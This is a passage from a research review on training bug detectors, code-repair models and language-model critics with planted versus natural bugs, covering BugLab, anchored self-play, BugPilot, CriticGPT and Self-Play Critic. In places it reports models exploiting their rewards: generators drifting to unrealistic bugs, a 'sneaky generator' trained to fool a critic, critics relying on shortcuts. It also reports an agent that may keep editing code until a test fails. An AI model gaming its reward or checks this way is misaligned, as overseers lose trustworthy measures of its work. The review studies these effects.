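One experiment separated the effect of the real bugs from that of the extra correct code by replacing the real bugs in the second phase with planted ones, while keeping the same proportions. The CuBERT detector then found 21 variable misuses with 38 false alarms, and 29 wrong operators with 79 false alarms. Training on a realistic amount of correct code was enough to remove most of the false alarms, but the detector needed training on real bugs to keep finding a useful number of them.

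He and colleagues also ran their full method on current open-source projects and inspected 100 warnings for each kind of bug. For variable misuse, 50 were bugs and another 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables. For operators, only six were bugs and 80 were style issues. After they filtered out the style warnings, a new sample contained 37 bugs. For argument swaps, 17 were bugs. The warnings were far more useful than BugLab's, even though these detectors had never trained against a learned selector.

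Adding real bugs to the training data can help substantially. In *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, Richter and Wehrheim (2022) trained a detector called RealiT in two phases, first on up to 100 random planted bugs per function and then on about 33,000 real fixes they had collected. On 2,028 bugs from PyPIBugs, joint accuracy was 25.1% after the first phase and 39.0% after both. This 13.9-point gain is much larger than the three points from BugLab's selector, though the training setups differ. The planted bugs were still necessary, because a detector trained only on the real fixes scored 12.7%.

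Richter and Wehrheim also tested whether real bugs help because of the mistakes or because of the functions they occur in. For the second phase, they used repaired versions of the real buggy functions with random bugs planted in them. Joint accuracy rose only to 27.7%, so most of the benefit must come from the mistakes. Training on real bugs also lowered accuracy on planted ones, from 77.4% to 67.1%, so a test on planted bugs would have wrongly ranked the detector lower after that training.

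RealiT used equal numbers of faulty and correct functions in both phases. Richter and Wehrheim believe this balance is the main reason its recall improved while recall fell in the experiments by He and colleagues. But RealiT also flagged 29.5% of correct functions as faulty. If it faced one faulty function for every 183 correct ones, its precision would be below 1%. The two methods use real bugs for different purposes, and a developer scanning a large project would probably prefer the detector that raises fewer false alarms. *How to Train Your Neural Bug Detector*, a later study by Richter and Wehrheim (2023), found that training with real fixes improved existing detectors by up to 170% on simple Python bugs.

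### Bugs that never reach a test set

All of these collections are built from fixes, so they contain only bugs that somebody noticed. PyPIBugs also leaves out bugs that a developer fixed while changing something else in the same file. Its bugs are probably harder to spot than the average mistake, since they survived at least some checking, but easier to spot than the bugs that remain in the code.

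A test set built from past fixes can also underrepresent long-lived bugs compared with the released code that a detector scans. Suppose two kinds of bug arise equally often, and developers usually fix one kind within a week and the other within a year. Each kind makes up half of the fixes in the project's history, but at any given moment, about 98% of the bugs still in the code are of the kind that takes longer to fix.

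The 19 bugs that BugLab found fit this pattern. Most were in unit tests, logging or error handling, where a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because the main features still work. Allamanis and colleagues believe that such bugs arise just as often elsewhere but that developers fix them sooner. If so, a detector might be more useful while a programmer is typing, before those bugs are fixed. None of these test sets measures how useful it would be then, because programmers fixed those bugs before committing their code.

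He and colleagues treat a function as correct if its history contains no matching fix, but some of these functions must contain bugs that nobody has found. If the detector finds one, the test counts it as a false alarm. This makes measured precision too low, although a detector measured at 1% would probably still be imprecise if these bugs were counted correctly. Inspecting warnings by hand avoids the problem but doesn't show how many bugs the detector missed.

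Collections of real bugs also shrink over time. For licensing reasons, PyPIBugs links to commits instead of including the code, and some projects have since disappeared. By 2024, Chen and colleagues could recover only 1,051 of its 1,278 variable misuses. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) could use only 349 of the 501 bugs in BugsInPy, a collection in which each bug comes with a failing test, partly because some of the original files were no longer available.

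### Bug-finding in late 2026

General-purpose language models have since changed how people look for bugs, but at first they too raised many false alarms. In *WitheredLeaf*, Chen, Rong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to find wrongly used names, which are much like BugLab's variable misuses. With careful prompting, it found 60% of planted examples, but it also reported bugs in nearly half of 66 ordinary functions from popular projects, and most of these reports were wrong. When GPT-4 was used directly on large amounts of code, fewer than 1% of its reports were correct.

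WitheredLeaf first uses two smaller models to predict each name from the surrounding code, then sends GPT-4 only the places where both predictions differ from what the programmer wrote. This raised precision to about 24%, and the system found 123 new bugs in 154 popular Python and C projects. Most of the improvement came from ruling out correct code before it reached GPT-4, and the method needs no planted bugs for training.

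By late 2026, researchers were using such models to find far more serious faults. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Calif discovered one of them in August while using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit PHP's code at OpenAI's expense. A team at Wiz, Google's security company, independently found both flaws a few weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. The flaws were errors in how PHP manages memory, well beyond any of the edits on BugLab's list.

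People still did much of the work. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes part of the achievement as turning a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working attacks within two weeks. The audits show that current models can help experts find important natural faults, but we can't tell from two confirmed flaws how many false leads the researchers had to check or how many other flaws they missed.

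## When generated bugs drift away from realistic ones

BugLab's selector can plant an unrealistic mix of bugs, but each bug is still a small edit from a fixed list. A language model that writes its own bugs isn't restricted to such edits, so during training it can drift towards bugs that people and other models would hardly ever produce. This drift could make a fixer or detector better at handling the generator's bugs but worse at handling natural ones.

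Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They trained models to repair bugs, so their results can't show how drift affects a detector's false alarms.

### The same tasks with bugs from four sources

Collections of bugs usually differ in many ways at once, including the programs, the tests and the length of the code. Choi and colleagues built a test set called BugSourceBench in which only the origin of the bug varies. They took short Python tasks from an existing collection, BigCodeBench, which supplies a description, a correct solution and tests for each task. They then obtained four faulty programs per task:

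| Source | How the faulty program came about |
|---|---|
| Human | Annotators made one to four small edits to the correct solution, imitating realistic slips such as off-by-one errors |
| Human-edited | GPT-5 mini tried to solve the task and failed, and annotators edited its attempt while keeping it wrong |
| Qwen errors | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and failed |
| gpt-oss errors | gpt-oss-20b tried to solve the task and failed |

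Every faulty program runs but fails at least one test. The main test set has 127 tasks and 508 bugs, four per task. The fixer receives the task, the faulty program and the test output, and writes a complete corrected program.

The source names are a little misleading. The "human" bugs are planted, since the annotators broke working code on purpose, whereas the bugs from the two language models are natural errors in code that was meant to work.

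Before training, the fixer repaired 58.3% of the human bugs but only about 7% of the errors from either model. This is probably because an annotator's bug leaves most of the correct solution in place, whereas a model's failed attempt may have misunderstood the task. The fixer was also the Qwen model that had made one set of errors, so it had already failed the tasks in that set.

### Gains that stop carrying over

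In ordinary self-play, a single model alternates between planting bugs and fixing them. Both skills improved in tests against frozen opponents. On BugSourceBench, however, the repair rate rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drops on the two sources that involved people.

It isn't clear how far self-play's repair rate on human bugs fell. Choi and colleagues used a separate set of tasks to choose which version of each model to test, and the chosen self-play model repaired 63.7% of human bugs, still more than the untrained model. Another of their tables lists 31.7% for self-play on the same bugs, with no explanation of the difference. The lower figure might come from a later point in training. When they repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model, self-play ended 0.8 percentage points below the untrained model on each of the two human-originated sources, a difference of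 one bug in 127. So self-play clearly stopped helping with realistic bugs, but the evidence that it made the model worse at fixing them than it was before training is mixed.

### Why the bugs become unrealistic

The generator's reward depends only on whether the bug is valid and how hard it is to fix. The fixer makes four attempts at each bug, and with the settings that Choi and colleagues used, the reward comes to

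$$r_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program doesn't run or passes every test} \\ -0.2 & \text{if none or all of the four repairs succeed} \\ 1 & \text{if one, two or three succeed} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the generator changes `can_board` so that it gives the wrong answer only when the number of seats is divisible by seven. Nobody would write that by mistake. But if the tests include a bus with 49 seats, and the fixer repairs the function in two of its four attempts, this bug earns the full reward of 1, which is the most a realistic bug such as swapping `<` for `<=` can earn.

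Once the fixer has learned to repair the `<=` bug every time, the reward for planting it drops to −0.2, and the generator has to switch to a different bug. There are far more ways to break a function than mistakes people tend to make, so the replacement is likely to be less realistic. As the generator produces common natural bugs less often, the ratio of natural to generated frequency in the earlier bound grows, and good performance on generated bugs guarantees less about performance on natural ones.

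Choi and colleagues infer this drift mainly from lower repair rates, which could have other causes. For example, the fixer might have overfitted to the 900 training tasks, though this is less likely because a modified version of self-play trained on the same tasks was more stable. Sharing parameters between the generator and fixer doesn't seem to be the cause either, because average performance was slightly worse when they had separate parameters.

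They also tried restricting the generator to edits from a fixed list, much as BugLab does. This rules out the strangest bugs, but also most of the mistakes that language models make. The resulting fixer repaired 59.8% of human bugs, slightly more than the untrained model, but only 3–4% of the model errors, about half as many as before training. Its average over the four sources was 23.4%, compared with 25.8% for the untrained model.

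### Two ways to anchor the training

Anchored self-play adds a reference set of 900 bugs, drawn equally from the four sources. These bugs belong to the training tasks, not the test tasks. The method uses them in two ways.

In reference mixing, the system occasionally gives the fixer a reference bug instead of a generated one. Only the fixer learns from these examples, because the generator did not produce them. When Choi and colleagues also updated the generator on them, the average repair rate fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

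The other is a reward for similarity. The system lists the differences between the correct program and the generated bug, and an embedding model turns this list into a vector. It then compares the vector with those of the five most similar reference bugs and calculates a score $s(b)$ between 0 and 1. A running average $B_t$ tracks how similar the generator's bugs have been lately, and a valid bug earns

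$$r(b) = r_{\text{base}}(b) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(s(b) - B_t\big), \qquad B_t = \beta B_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{s}_t.$$

Here $\bar{s}_t$ is the mean similarity of the latest batch, $\beta$ is 0.99, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and clipping keeps the similarity term within a fixed range. If the running average is 0.6, a bug with a similarity of 0.7 gains 0.02 and one with a similarity of 0.5 loses 0.02.

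These amounts are small beside a base reward of 1, but they can still matter because training compares the four bugs generated for the same task and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread. Suppose all four are suitably difficult and have similarities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Without the similarity term, their rewards would be equal and the generator would learn nothing from them. With it, the most realistic bug gets an advantage of about +1.41 and the least realistic gets about −1.41. Similarity therefore works mostly as a tiebreaker, with a strong effect when validity and difficulty don't separate the bugs.

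Subtracting the running average makes no difference in this example, because it shifts all four rewards equally. It matters when some bugs are invalid, since those get −1 and no similarity term. Without the subtraction, a valid bug of average similarity would get an extra 0.12 just for being valid.

The score measures how similar two edits' embeddings are, which isn't quite the same as how likely a person is to make those edits. Changing `<` to `<=` or to `>` gives nearly identical text, but the first is a much more plausible mistake.

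### How much anchoring helped

The next table gives the percentage of bugs repaired. Fixer-only training uses bugs from an untrained generator as well as the same 900 reference bugs.

| Source of bugs | No training | Fixer only | Ordinary self-play | Anchored to all four sources | Anchored to human bugs only | Anchored to model errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.4 |
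| Human-edited | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen errors | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss errors | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 34.4 |

(The paper prints the last two averages the other way round, but the scores for the separate sources give the values shown here.)

Anchoring to all four sources raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play. The gain was about 11 points on model errors and 3.4 points on the two human-originated sources together. Anchoring also beat fixer-only training by 8.2 points, so practice on realistic bugs alone can't explain the improvement.

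On human bugs alone, anchoring gained 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks. A version with a different embedding model scored 63.3% on them, slightly below ordinary self-play, although its average matched the main version's. With the DeepSeek model, anchoring gained 7.5 points on human bugs, so it may well help with those too. But the evidence is much stronger for model errors, which are the only natural faults in the test.

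Reference mixing and the similarity reward seem to work much better together than separately. Mixing alone added 0.4 points to the average and the similarity reward alone added 1.8, but the combination added 7.0. Choi and colleagues suggest that the similarity reward keeps the generator's bugs realistic, while mixing keeps the fixer training on real examples as those bugs change. Several variants of the full method, with different embedding models or numbers of neighbours, averaged between 34.7% and 36.4%, so its score is fairly stable. The score for ordinary self-play is less certain because the tables conflict.

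Even a small reference set helped. Repair rates improved with 50 reference bugs and kept rising as the set grew.

The choice of reference bugs had less predictable effects. Human references gave the best result on human bugs, as expected. But compared with the mixed set, references consisting only of model errors gave worse results on model errors and better results on both human-originated sources. If anchoring simply steered the fixer towards whatever was in the reference set, the opposite should have happened. A more varied set may be useful in itself, or some of these differences may be due to chance.

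Anchoring also helped more with some kinds of mistakes than others. Compared with ordinary self-play, it raised the repair rate from 18% to 29% for misused library functions and from 16% to 21% for logic errors. The rate went from 37% to 36% for wrong values, such as an incorrect constant or variable, which are the mistakes closest to the bugs that BugLab plants.

### Whether the results carry over to other bugs

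The annotators' bugs are a doubtful substitute for programmers' own mistakes. These bugs fail 66% of a task's tests on average, and almost a third fail every test, unlike most natural bugs in released code. The annotators knew that each bug had to fail a test, and someone imitating an off-by-one error may make a more obvious one than someone who makes the error by accident.

The reference bugs also come from the same sources as the test bugs. The tasks differ, but the annotation procedure and the models are the same, and Choi and colleagues found that bugs from the same source cluster together in the embedding space. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning patterns specific to these sources. *RXSynth* shows, using Java bugs generated from real examples, that more extreme overlap can greatly inflate results. Classifiers trained to tell faulty methods from repaired ones had areas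 under the ROC curve of about 0.55 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. When the training data could include synthetic relatives of the test bugs, one classifier reached 0.83.

Choi and colleagues also tested anchoring on an outside collection of bugs, DebugBench, where it raised the repair rate from 58.7% to 60.3%. But these bugs are planted too, and according to *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026), GPT-4 made some of them unrealistic, with variable values that mention the bug and broken expressions that contain the word "bug".

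Another of their experiments is more informative about natural errors. They had two larger models, with 32 and 33 billion parameters, attempt programming tasks, and used the small fixers to correct their code. The 33-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder, solved 29.5% of the tasks by itself. Two rounds of repair raised this to 37.8% with the ordinary self-play fixer and to 43.3% with the anchored one. After one round, the two fixers were less than a percentage point apart. DeepSeek-Coder had not supplied any of the reference bugs, so at least some of the benefit extends to errors from an unfamiliar model.

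All the fixers in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters, and much larger models already do better without this training. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, repaired 45% of the Qwen errors and 50% of the gpt-oss errors, compared with 21% for the anchored fixer. A stronger model might drift less because it has seen more real code, or it might drift more because it can invent more elaborate bugs.

Drift isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues used no similarity reward in Self-Play SWE-RL, yet their fixer improved steadily on real software issues. The injector made some of its bugs by reversing old changes that people had written, which may have limited drift. The fixer did worse when trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play than when it kept getting new ones, so a generator that adapts can be useful even though it can also drift.

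Anchoring has worked outside programming too. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a model that writes its own practice questions in mathematics and general reasoning. The model used human data equal to 1–5% of a conventional training set, and it matched or beat some systems trained on far more labelled examples.

### Bugs that arise by accident

Developers can collect mistakes that a model makes while doing something else, instead of rewarding a generator for imitating natural mistakes. In BugPilot, Sonwane and colleagues asked a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to add a feature to an existing project without breaking anything. If an existing test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. They compared this method, called FeatAdd, with BugInstruct, in which they asked the same agent to introduce subtle bugs on purpose.

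The next table shows how often three models repaired bugs from these methods and two existing collections. R2E-Gym reverses changes that people made to real projects, while SWE-smith plants bugs with rules and language models.

| Source of bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| BugInstruct | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
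| FeatAdd | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were the hardest for the two stronger models, but GPT-4o had more trouble with the deliberate ones.

The accidental bugs were also more varied. Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort the bugs into ten categories, and FeatAdd's were spread most evenly, in proportions close to those of real bugs. Most of the BugInstruct bugs involved shared data or corrupted program state, which were the kinds of bug the instructions suggested. Broader instructions might have produced more varied deliberate bugs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intention.

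The accidental bugs were much less realistic in size. The average FeatAdd change added a net 416 lines, including documentation, and touched 4.2 files, compared with 6 lines and 1.2 files in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the bugs' difficulty may come from searching through so much new code.

Not every accidental bug is really a fault. In one published example, the agent added a new category of fake data to a library, and a test failed because it was written for the old list of categories. In another, the agent had improved the contrast of some color schemes, and the test failed with a message that included congratulations and a request to update the stored values. A programmer would probably change the test in both cases. A diagram of the procedure also shows the agent continuing to change the code until a test fails, so some bugs may be less accidental than they seem.

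Sonwane and colleagues then compared the bugs as training material. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs from the two existing collections, then on 1,200 more from a single source. The second round raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 51.9% when the repairs were of accidental bugs, and left it unchanged when they were of deliberate ones. Repairs from R2E-Gym raised it to 50.7%, and those from SWE-smith to 50.5%. Reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs gave 52.4%, and training on a larger mixture of every source except the deliberate bugs gave 54.6%.

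A gain of two points is about ten of the 500 issues, and it did not appear in a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. That model's score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same extra training on accidental bugs, though it rose to 42.2% with reinforcement learning. So the accidental bugs were probably only slightly better training material than the deliberate ones.

*SWE-at-Scale* compared realism in a more controlled way, by generating bugs in the same files as real ones. Three experienced engineers judged which bug in each pair they would be more likely to meet at work. Asking a language model to rewrite a function from scratch, and keeping the rewrites that broke a test, produced more realistic bugs than asking it to insert a bug. In the best case, the engineers chose the rewritten version over the real bug 51.8% of the time.

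Bugs from a model trained to reverse 13,407 real fixes scored higher still, at 55.9% and 61.2% for two versions of the model. Generated bugs can't be more realistic than real ones, so a score above 50% suggests that the engineers were judging how typical a bug looked. A generator could therefore score well by avoiding the unusual bugs that real projects also contain.

In the same comparison, FeatAdd's bugs were realistic but hard to collect, because adding a feature often breaks nothing. Sonwane and colleagues expected them to become harder to collect as coding models improve. By October 2026, three of the four models that *SWE-at-Scale* tested could resolve more than 90% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Developers may have to use weaker models to get enough accidental bugs, and those models might make different mistakes.

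### Realistic bugs for detectors

There is older evidence that realistic planted bugs can help a detector. Patra and Pradel's *Semantic bug seeding* (2021) introduced SemSeed, which copies real JavaScript mistakes into new places. Suppose a programmer wrote `process.platform !== 'win32'` and later corrected it to `process.platform === 'darwin'`. SemSeed reduces the fix to a pattern in which the comparison operator and the string both change. It then looks for code with similar names, such as `process.arch === 'x64'`, and uses word vectors to find a string that relates to `'x64'` as `'win32'` relates to `'darwin'`. It finds `'x86'`, so it plants `process.arch !== 'x86'`.

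Patra and Pradel took patterns from 2,880 older fixes and checked whether SemSeed could use them to recreate 720 newer bugs. Only 53 of the newer bugs shared a pattern with an older bug and used words available to the system. SemSeed recreated 47 of those 53 exactly, while a version that ignored the meaning of names recreated 16. But SemSeed still recreated less than 7% of all the newer bugs, so imitating known mistakes leaves out most future ones.

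The bugs were still very useful for training. Patra and Pradel trained a detector called DeepBugs on either random bugs or SemSeed's, and tested it on 412 real bugs of two kinds. Training on SemSeed's bugs raised recall from 7% to 53% at the same threshold, with roughly the same precision, even though there were only about 515,000 of them, compared with 3.7 million random bugs. SemSeed gets no feedback from the detector, so the improvement came from realism, not from seeking out hard cases. He et al. point out that turning real bugs into patterns loses some information, which is one reason they trained directly on real bugs in their second phase.

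More recent work on hardware suggests that realism still matters for much stronger detectors. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed 42 hardware designs, each with either a bug from model-written code or a simple planted change such as a swapped operator. The models missed the model-written bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504. A swapped operator may be easier to spot because the rest of the design is correct, while a model's mistake is in code it wrote to look right.

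Bugs from one specially trained generator at first seemed far harder, and most reviewers appeared to miss 30–50% of them. All of these apparent misses came from three items whose labels came from faulty simulations. On the remaining items, nine of the twelve reviewers missed nothing. The reviewers' most common mistake was rejecting correct designs, which more realistic planted bugs would not have revealed.

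## Critics trained on planted mistakes and tested on language models' own errors

A critic is a language model that points out errors in an answer, usually with an explanation. The answer may be code, mathematical working or a summary of a document. In most of this research another language model wrote the answer, so the natural errors are those that models make in ordinary use. These are plentiful, but labelling them is slow because someone has to follow the reasoning to see where it goes wrong.

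Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, give an example of a planted error that is easy to miss. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the next roll is a 2, which is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one. The generator's faulty step averages the two to get 1/4. The arithmetic is right, but the step weights the two cases equally when an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is 2/9. Earlier in training, the same generator made the simpler error of miscounting the odd faces.

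### Contractors as the adversary

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid people to create hard examples instead of training a generator. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They ran an existing critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues replaced that critic twice during the project, so the contractors then had to write bugs that the new critic would sometimes miss.

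The requirement was loose. A bug that the critic finds 80% of the time would still meet it in about half of cases (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), and the researchers did not strictly enforce it. They still report that the requirement made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. A search procedure then generated many critiques of each answer and used the reward model to choose among them, which let the researchers balance thoroughness against the risk of false claims.

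McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on held-out planted bugs and on natural ones. The natural set consisted of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already marked down for a clear problem. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 60.5–65.1%, and the more usual 95% interval would be roughly 58–67%. (OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also gives a figure of 63% for natural bugs, but for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.)

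The smaller lead on natural bugs doesn't necessarily mean that CriticGPT found fewer of them. A person had already caught every bug in that set, so the contractors competing with CriticGPT also had an easier task. Preference also depends on accuracy and brevity, as well as on finding the bug. CriticGPT made more trivial complaints and invented more bugs than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT.

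There is more direct evidence that the planted bugs narrowed what CriticGPT looked for. Without the search procedure, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had much more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a more comparable model trained on ordinary ChatGPT data.

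Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs than critics trained with planted bugs, although GPT-4, not people, judged this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower-quality rankings were the reason. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when the code had no known bug, whereas a planted bug gave them something definite to look for. If this explanation is right, planted bugs may have helped mainly by providing a reference answer. Easier planted bugs might have done the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the adversarial check was necessary.

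### Errors that nobody had caught

The natural test set has the same bias as collections of past bug fixes. Two other experiments by McAleese and colleagues avoid this bias, but their results conflict.

In one test, researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated answers previously rated flawless without seeing a critique, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. The critic therefore seems to have found errors that people had missed, though the critique may have persuaded some reviewers too easily. The two figures also cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those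 in which the critic reported a problem.

The other experiment used competitive programming problems, where tests establish which programs are correct whether or not anyone has noticed the bug. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to pick the passing one. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to get a correct one for each hard problem but used little compute on the critiques, and they suspect that this imbalance explains the result.

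OpenAI's later code reviewer works quite differently. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that earlier research such as CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run code, and its developers put precision before recall. They want it to report a possible bug only if

$$pB > V + (1-p)F,$$

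where $p$ is the probability that the report is right, $B$ is the cost that catching a real bug saves, $V$ is the cost of checking the report, and $F$ is the damage that a false alarm does. Suppose that catching a real bug saves an hour, checking any report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A report is then worth making if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. A team that loses trust in the reviewer after a few false alarms would need a much higher threshold.

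Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and the figure was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These are useful measures of whether people act on the comments, but they don't count the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on issues that people had already identified, so their test also leaves out bugs that people missed. Their account doesn't mention planted bugs in the reviewer's training, so it gives no evidence on whether planting them helps.

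### A learned adversary for mathematical reasoning

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant the bugs, which might make the bugs more like an assistant's usual mistakes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did something similar for mathematics in *SPC*. Their system, Self-Play Critic, has a "sneaky generator" that turns one correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and a critic that judges whether the step is correct. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

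Before being trained against each other, both models are trained on PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 model-written solution steps that people have labelled as right or wrong. The generator learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones that a model actually wrote at the same point in the solution. This teaches it to make realistic errors, and a penalty during later training keeps it from moving too far from this starting point. The system therefore depends on human labels, even though the adversarial training needs none.

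During the game, a third model, the solver, checks whether each altered step is wrong. It completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver gets the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

This rule judges a step only by its consequences, so it rejects mistakes that the solver later corrects and can accept a correct step after which the solver happens to fail. For example, if the solver still had a 20% chance of success on each attempt after the altered step, four attempts would all fail 41% of the time.

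If the critic identifies a valid error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic accepts the step, the rewards are reversed. The generator also gets −1 when its step fails the solver's check. When Chen and colleagues left these failed attempts out of the generator's training, only 12.1% of its altered steps were valid, down from 21.5% before it had played against the critic.

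They tested the critic on errors that language models made while solving problems. ProcessBench contains solutions from 12 models, and DeltaBench contains much longer reasoning from models such as DeepSeek's R1. People labelled the steps in both, as in PRM800K. Each test used equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. In the table, round 0 is the critic trained on PRM800K, before any self-play.

| Measure | Original Qwen model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
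|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average accuracy | 62.8% | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps reported | 81.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 24.1% | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps reported | 74.7% | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 21.8% | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

Accuracy on ProcessBench rose by 6.9 points over the two rounds of self-play. Since the test errors came from many models and nobody had planted them, the gain is fairly good evidence that training on planted errors can carry over to natural ones.

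### How much the adversary contributed

Most of the gain came before the generator was trained to fool the critic. In round 1, the critic trained on errors from a generator that had only been trained to imitate the wrong steps in PRM800K, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Round 2 used a generator trained on the results of the first games and raised accuracy by another 0.9 points.

The critic's own failures did influence its training in round 1. It wrote four critiques of each altered step, and the researchers paired successful critiques with unsuccessful ones of the same step. Without this pairing, accuracy reached only 75.0%. The critic therefore trained on errors that it caught some of the time, but the researchers selected these from the generator's output and did not train the generator to produce them.

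Even the 0.9-point gain may not be due to the improved generator. A difference this small could be chance, and the round 2 critic also trained on more examples, about 13,200 compared with 6,400 in round 1. Chen and colleagues could have tested the effect of the extra examples by collecting them from the original generator, but they don't report doing so.

The generator improved at its own task. At first, 21.5% of its altered steps passed the solver's check, and 20.6% of those fooled the original critic, so about 4% of all its attempts succeeded. After two rounds, the figures were 33.6% and 30.3%, and about 10% of attempts succeeded. The generator's success rate more than doubled, but the critic showed little or no further improvement on natural errors.

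### When one player is too strong

Training data from a weak generator can lower a critic's accuracy. In an alternative second round, Chen and colleagues had the round 1 generator play the round 1 critic, and the generator won only 13.2% of the games. Mixing the resulting data with first-round data lowered accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then had the same generator play the original critic. It won 32.5% of those games, and they used the data to train the critic that scored 77.7%.

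The paper compares this to chess players, who improve most against opponents of similar strength, and suggests that the failed critic overfitted. The comparison between the two critics is suggestive, but it may not isolate the effect of balance. The successful critic started again from round 0, but the paper doesn't specify where the failed one started. If it continued from round 1, it trained on the first round's data twice.

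A critic can also be too weak for its generator. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a critic that learned to tell real reasoning from generated imitations. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it soon relied on shortcuts that scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from. The developers switched to a critic at least as large as the generator and stopped its initial training once it favored the real example by a modest margin. This setup is closer to a generative adversarial network than to error detection, but a critic that looks for errors could rely on similar shortcuts if planted errors have a telltale style.

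Juneja and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and critic separately, using models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the critic, and enlarging both raised the accuracy of the assisted solvers by about 3.8 points. Size wasn't the only difference, because the larger model was from the older Llama 2 family and the smaller one from Llama 3.1. Still, the result suggests that the generator's ability to produce varied errors may limit what the critic can learn.

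### Fewer false alarms, but more missed errors

Self-Play Critic became much less likely to flag steps as wrong over the two rounds, a change that isn't visible in its average scores. On DeltaBench, its recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, so the final critic missed about 86 more of the 771 errors. The share of correct steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, so its false-positive rate fell, the opposite of what happened with BugLab's selector. One likely reason is that the critic kept training on correct steps alongside the planted errors.

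Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. If one step in 20 were wrong, the critic's precision on DeltaBench would rise from 5.9% to 8.0%. Someone who must read every warning would prefer the later version, but someone checking a medical calculation might not accept the extra missed errors. On PRM800K, the final critic was better on both measures.

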